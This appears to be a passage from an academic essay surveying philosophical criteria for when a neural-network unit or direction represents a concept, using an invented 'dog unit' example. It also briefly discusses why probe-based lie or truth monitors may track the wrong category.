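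Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to deal with alien contents. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. Our content might be similar to the alien one, or part of it, as a description of a painting gives some of what the painting shows. The two might also be related more systematically. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but someone who hears one can usually use the other in its place. The second, integration, is to learn the new content ourselves. We could invent a word for whatever the system is sorting by, look at many examples, and try to apply the word to the same cases the system picks out.

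For a unit, integration might mean that researchers give it a new name and use examples to learn when it fires. This is most likely to work if the unit sorts things into two groups, because some of our words do this too. Cappelen and Dever's harder example is a system that draws maps and keeps changing its own methods, until its maps mix distances, times and political relations in a way nobody can follow. The system may not believe or want anything, so we might not be able to translate its maps by working out its beliefs and desires, as philosophers have often thought we could do with strangers.

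Alien content is also an easy excuse for a bad label, because someone can always claim that a unit's unexpected firings reflect a concept humans don't have. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a set of examples or a formula that predicts the unit's firing on new passages better than the label "dog" does, and signs that the unexpected firings help the model. If they do help, researchers should stop counting them as errors, even before anyone can say what the unit represents.

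This matters for a monitor that relies on a direction labelled "lie". The model might group some lies with tactful omissions and certain kinds of fiction, and classify other lies separately. The monitor would then miss those other lies even if the direction worked exactly as training had shaped it to, and a more accurate probe for the model's own category would miss them too.

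## Criteria proposed for saying that a unit represents a concept

Researchers who want to check a label such as "dog" or "lie" need criteria they can apply before philosophers agree on a theory of content. Since 2023, several philosophers and scientists have proposed conditions that a state should meet to count as representing something, and researchers can test many of them in a real network. Most proposals require that the network use the information the state carries. They differ more on whether a representation must be capable of being wrong.

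### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone might explain the error by saying that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it wrongly.

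Harding divides a network at one layer. The part before the layer turns each input into an activation vector, and the part after it turns the vector into an output. The network also has a task, with a measure of how good each output is. The layer's activations represent a property if three conditions hold:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
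3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding takes these conditions from existing work in philosophy and uses Shea's theory to show why they matter. Harding intends them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. A later version of the paper adds that researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

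To test for information, we train a probe and measure its average loss on new inputs, as for the animals in the dark but with logarithms to base 2. If H is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, then

> mutual information ≥ H − average loss.

For the dog unit, H is about 0.29 bits. A probe that assigns dogs a probability of 90% when the unit fires and 0.5% when it is silent has an average loss of about 0.07 bits, so the unit carries at least 0.22 bits of information about dogs. A worse probe would give a lower figure, so one probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

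Use is harder to test. We know exactly what arithmetic the later layers do, but this doesn't tell us how they extract information about parts of speech or dogs. Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the ways in which the later layers might read a property. A probe is a plausible stand-in if it is no larger than it needs to be, and perhaps only if it is linear. We then look for a change to the activation vector that has two effects:

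- It makes every plausible probe for the property less certain.
- It leaves the predictions of plausible probes for all other properties almost the same.

For instance, a probe that goes from 98% to 60% confident that a passage is about dogs becomes less certain by about 0.8 bits. If the change also makes the output worse in the way we would expect, the network was using the information. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but this isn't evidence that it was using information about number. Harding would suspect the change had disturbed some other property.

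To test for misrepresentation, we push the activations until the probes' predictions move closer to the true label, without changing other properties. In the waltz example, we push the activations towards "noun". If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, it had misrepresented the word. Patching in activations from a sentence with an ordinary noun is a less reliable test, because it assumes that BERT represented that noun correctly.

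This test can find only mistakes that a network actually makes, so there is nothing to correct in a network that always gets parts of speech right. Such a network could still meet the condition, which requires only that mistakes be possible. To check, we can use another intervention that Harding describes and push the network's activations towards a false label. If the network then behaves as if a noun were a verb, we have some reason to think that the same activations would misrepresent the noun if they occurred naturally.

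### What the tests assume

Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so Harding treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. Researchers can train several probes for the property and require the intervention to affect all of them. They can also train probes for the other properties that appear in rival explanations. Since no intervention will leave everything else unchanged, they can compare its side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

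Existing methods fall short of the ideal. Elazar and colleagues' method for BERT trains linear probes one after another and deletes the directions each one relies on. This may leave information that a nonlinear probe can still read, and it may delete too much, because a probe for another property may rely on the same directions. Harding suggests adjusting the activations in small steps to reduce the sum of the loss of the probe for the target property and a penalty for changing what the other probes predict. Researchers would have to choose how heavily to penalise each change.

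The tests also assume that the network's output reveals what the intervention did. If the intervention is on an early layer, later layers may compensate for the change or respond to it in strange ways. Harding proposes looking at what the network would predict after each later layer, instead of at the final output.

The most important assumption is about the task, which Harding leaves the researcher to specify. Harding therefore doesn't have to settle whether a language model's states are really about the world, but representation becomes relative to a task. In Williams's example of a Polish capital that has moved, one researcher might score a model on whether its answers are true, and another on how well it predicts what people write. The two could disagree about whether the same activations were a misrepresentation, and Harding's tests wouldn't show that either was wrong.

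### Usable or used?

Many scientists use "representation" for states that would fail Harding's use condition, or that nobody has tested for use. Baker and colleagues distinguish four questions about a state: whether it carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format makes it usable, and whether the system uses it. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls isn't useful information unless the rat can climb out. Signals from the retina contain useful information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain needs several more processing steps to make it usable.

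The permissive notion common in machine learning requires only that a unit carry information about the concept. Neuroscientists often also look for a usable format. For example, they say part of a monkey's visual cortex represents kinds of object partly because a linear decoder can read them from its activity. Some philosophers insist that the system must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank these notions, since each suits a different kind of research. They point out that whether a format is usable depends on the reader, as an encrypted file is usable only by someone with the key.

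Information alone can't explain error. Someone who puts on glasses that reverse left and right will reach to the wrong side, though her visual system still carries as much information about where things are. Baker and colleagues explain how usefulness can help. If some brain cells respond to both faces and electrical outlets, they carry information about "face or outlet". If we assume their task is to identify other people, we can call the response to an outlet a mistake. This solves the disjunction problem only if we have a good reason to assign the cells that task rather than the task of finding anything that looks like a face.

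Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires that a system actually use the information, but not that the use lead to success. On this account, a system represents something if one of its states carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These conditions are together sufficient, and Yetman leaves open whether they are necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to a driver, because nothing the driver does in relation to the ink depends on the map.

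Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than successful behaviour because someone can use a good map and still reliably fail. A person who always lines up the map's north with south on a compass will keep getting lost, but is still using the map. On Harding's test, the person might seem not to be using it, because removing the map's information could improve their navigation. Yetman's condition gives the better answer here. Harding's test works best on inputs where the network succeeds, which is where Harding recommends applying it.

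The main alternative, in Yetman's view, is that a language model works like a giant look-up table, matching inputs to outputs that it has memorised. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman uses two experiments to argue that some models can go beyond their tables:

- Li and colleagues retrained their Othello network without a quarter of the tree of possible games. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the ordinary network.
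- Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they systematically rotated the pairs, so that the model could no longer rely on pairs it had memorised, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it was 13%.

Simple memorisation is a poor explanation of these results. But Yetman warns that no behaviour can prove that a system has a representation. A driver who finds her children's school from an unfamiliar place might have a mental map, but she might also have tried every road or followed a rule like "take every second right turn". Telling these apart requires looking inside the system. Li's interventions on the Othello network's internal activations are therefore stronger evidence of a representation than the network's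 legal moves.

### From concepts to beliefs

A monitor for lies needs to know more than what a passage is about. It needs a state that marks statements as true or false from the model's point of view. Economists can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if one of them is true and letting her choose which. A language model has no bank account, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that meets four requirements, each to a greater or lesser degree:

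| Requirement | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks most true statements as true where the model should know the answer | Use settled facts |
| Coherence | It treats related statements consistently | Reword, negate and combine statements |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Apply one method of reading it to, say, cities and numbers |
| Use | It helps guide what the model writes | Change it and look at the output |

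Accuracy is necessary because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a probe that is accurate on one set of sentences may fail on another. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that seemed to detect truth with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

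Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. It should also give the same answer to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence isn't enough on its own, though, because a state that tracked the truth in an imaginary world would also be coherent.

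Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four requirements to language models. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training probes on varied data produced directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. These results are encouraging, but a direction for "most people believe this" might meet the requirements nearly as well. Widely held beliefs about settled facts are mostly true and fairly consistent, cover many subjects, and help a model predict what people write.

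### Conditions on the investigation

Hu and colleagues offer five principles for reasoning from experiments, not a definition of representation. Researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses, distinguish having an effect from having a particular role, work out how different roles depend on each other, and look for what stays the same across conditions. If nothing about the original units stays the same, researchers may need to start again with larger ones. Measurement affects every step. For instance, the result of activation patching can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use.

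Hu and colleagues illustrate the principle about dependence with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. If a network had two dog units that worked like this, a researcher might have to delete both to see that the network used them.

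Some theorists have a more demanding notion of representation in mind. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes it from natural information, such as smoke carries about fire, and from statistical encoding, as when a network's activations reflect patterns in its training data. A state of the more demanding kind has three marks:

1. It stands for some particular target.
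2. Later operations are sensitive to what it is about, not just to its position in a statistical space.
3. It can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only to an outside observer.

Wu wants to explain the origin of states that have these marks, but doesn't claim that every representation must have them. Wu argues that the main theories of mind try to explain how a system first came to represent, but assume that it already does. Wu also argues that language models make this problem urgent because it is unclear whether they have ever begun to represent.

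Sensitivity to content is hard to test because a later layer can respond only to the numbers it receives. We could check whether the layer responds to dogs in the same way in a vet's notes and in a medieval poem, where the surrounding words are very different. But a critic could always suggest a subtler statistical pattern that the two passages share. The criterion about error is easier to test. If a "puppy" in a story turns out to be a fox cub, we could check whether the model corrects its earlier state or only adds a new one.

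### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ in how well they handle chance matches, confounds and errors by the network. None of them has a general way to choose between properties that always occur together.

| Proposal | What it requires | Theory of content behind it | Problems it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | Information, use in a task, possible error | Mostly normative, though meant to suit other theories | Chance, any confounds that researchers control for, and errors relative to the task |
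| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity, use | Interpretive theories of belief, with decision theory | Chance and some confounds; allows for some false beliefs |
| Yetman | Exploitable information, robust behaviour, a causal role | Causal and contextual, with ideas from Shea | Chance, and confounds unrelated to the behaviour |
| Hu and colleagues | Evidence about unit, use, role, organisation and stability | None in particular | Chance, and confounds that interventions can separate |
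| Wu | A target, sensitivity to content, possible error for the system itself | None in particular | Requires that error be possible, but treats what fixes content as a separate question |
| Baker and colleagues | Information, usability or use, depending on the research | None; compares existing notions | Chance, and errors once researchers specify a task or a reader |

### What we can say about the dog unit

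We can apply the tests to the dog unit in stages. All the results below are invented, and they describe a different version of the unit from the one that fired on most house cats.

| Evidence | Invented result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One corpus | Fires on 450 of 500 passages about dogs and 50 of 9,500 others | "Usually fires when dogs are mentioned in this corpus" |
| New passages and chance baselines | Rates barely change; no unit does nearly as well with shuffled labels or in a network with random weights | "Carries information about dogs, thanks to training" |
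| Contrasting passages | Fires on 88% of passages about wild dogs, 4% about house cats and 3% about leads and vets without dogs | "Responds to dogs rather than to pets or dog equipment" |
| Deletion | Where "barked" is the right next word, its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.12; predictions about cats and verb tenses barely change | "The network uses this information about dogs to predict text" |
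| Correction | In 34 of 40 passages about foxes that made the unit fire, turning it down improves the next prediction | "Represents dogs for the task of predicting text, and sometimes misrepresents foxes as dogs" |
| Other kinds of text | The same results hold in recipes, dialogue and news | "Represents dogs", with the task and the range of texts understood |

After the second stage, a machine-learning researcher who requires only that the unit carry information about dogs could say that it "represents dogs". This would mislead readers who took it to mean that the network uses the unit to keep track of dogs. Someone who follows Harding would wait for the fourth stage and would also need a reason to think that error is possible, which the fifth stage provides.

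Correction also tests the label, as deletion did for the unit that fired on hot dogs. If turning the unit down on passages about foxes had made the predictions worse, "canine" might have been a better label. If it had made no difference, this test would have given us no evidence of a mistake, even though "dog" doesn't fit foxes.

"Represents dogs" is still shorthand, because none of these results favours "there is a dog" over "this passage is about a dog" as the unit's content. A normative theorist could also accept every number in the table and still reject the label if training had preserved the unit for some other reason and its effect on "barked" were a side effect.

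### Distributed codes and thermostats

Harding's conditions apply to the activations of a whole layer, so they don't require a separate unit for each concept. But leaving other properties unchanged may be impossible when concepts share neurons. In the earlier example with two neurons, the directions for dogs, tax and football were 120° apart, so the three projections always add up to zero, and we can't reduce the dog projection without changing at least one of the others. If both others had to stay exactly the same, no intervention could show that the network used its information about dogs, even though a later layer could tell the three topics apart perfectly.

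Harding asks only that the other probes' predictions stay approximately the same, which makes the condition more reasonable. But researchers then have to decide how much change to allow, and a network that packs more concepts into the same space will need a looser limit. Uniformity may also be too strict, because a network could have one direction for truths about numbers and another for truths about cities, and use both well.

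A thermostat raises the opposite worry. A metal strip inside bends as it warms and switches off the heating. The strip's position carries information about the room's temperature, and the thermostat uses this information to keep the temperature steady. If someone puts a lamp next to the strip, the heating goes off too early, and bending the strip to match the room's real temperature corrects this. So the strip meets all three of Harding's conditions and all four of Yetman's.

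As with the oven controller, one could accept that the strip represents temperature, if "represents" is only meant to help explain how a mechanism works. Ramsey would still ask what the word adds to an explanation in terms of metal and heat. Harding is concerned with representations in parts of systems, not with the beliefs of a person or a whole model. A thermostat can have such representations without having beliefs, so passing the same tests would not show that a model believes or understands anything. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard is better suited to claims about belief, because it requires a state that covers negations and combinations of statements, which a thermostat lacks. Wu's condition on error also seems to exclude the thermostat, because nothing inside it registers that the lamp has caused a failure.

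### Contents that always occur together

Harding's test can't distinguish between two properties that have the same label on every possible input, such as having three sides and having three angles. Any successful probe for one is also a successful probe for the other. To show that a network uses the information about sides, we must intervene to make the probes for sides less certain. To show that it isn't using the information about angles instead, the intervention must leave the predictions of the probes for angles almost unchanged. These are the same probes, so no intervention can thoroughly meet the first requirement while also meeting the second. "Three sides" can pass if we don't control for angles, but "three angles" can pass in the same way if we don't control for sides.

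Harding accepts that a network's content may be indeterminate in such cases. One might still use a theory of content to choose between the properties, for instance by picking the one that explains the network's success more directly, but this choice would go beyond what the interventions show.

Other pairs of properties occur together only because of the inputs that researchers can use. "Dog" and "household pet" could be distinguished once the corpus included wild dogs and house cats. "True" and "believed by most Westerners" are harder to separate, because researchers test for truth with settled facts that most people accept. Popular misconceptions might work as test cases, but a model trained on what people write may reproduce them. Arithmetic may be more useful, because most people have no opinion about the product of two seven-digit numbers, but a model might work it out. If the supposed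 truth direction classifies the right product as true and wrong ones as false, popular belief is a poor explanation of what it tracks in arithmetic. To draw the same conclusion about medicine or history, researchers would need evidence that the network uses the direction in the same way there.
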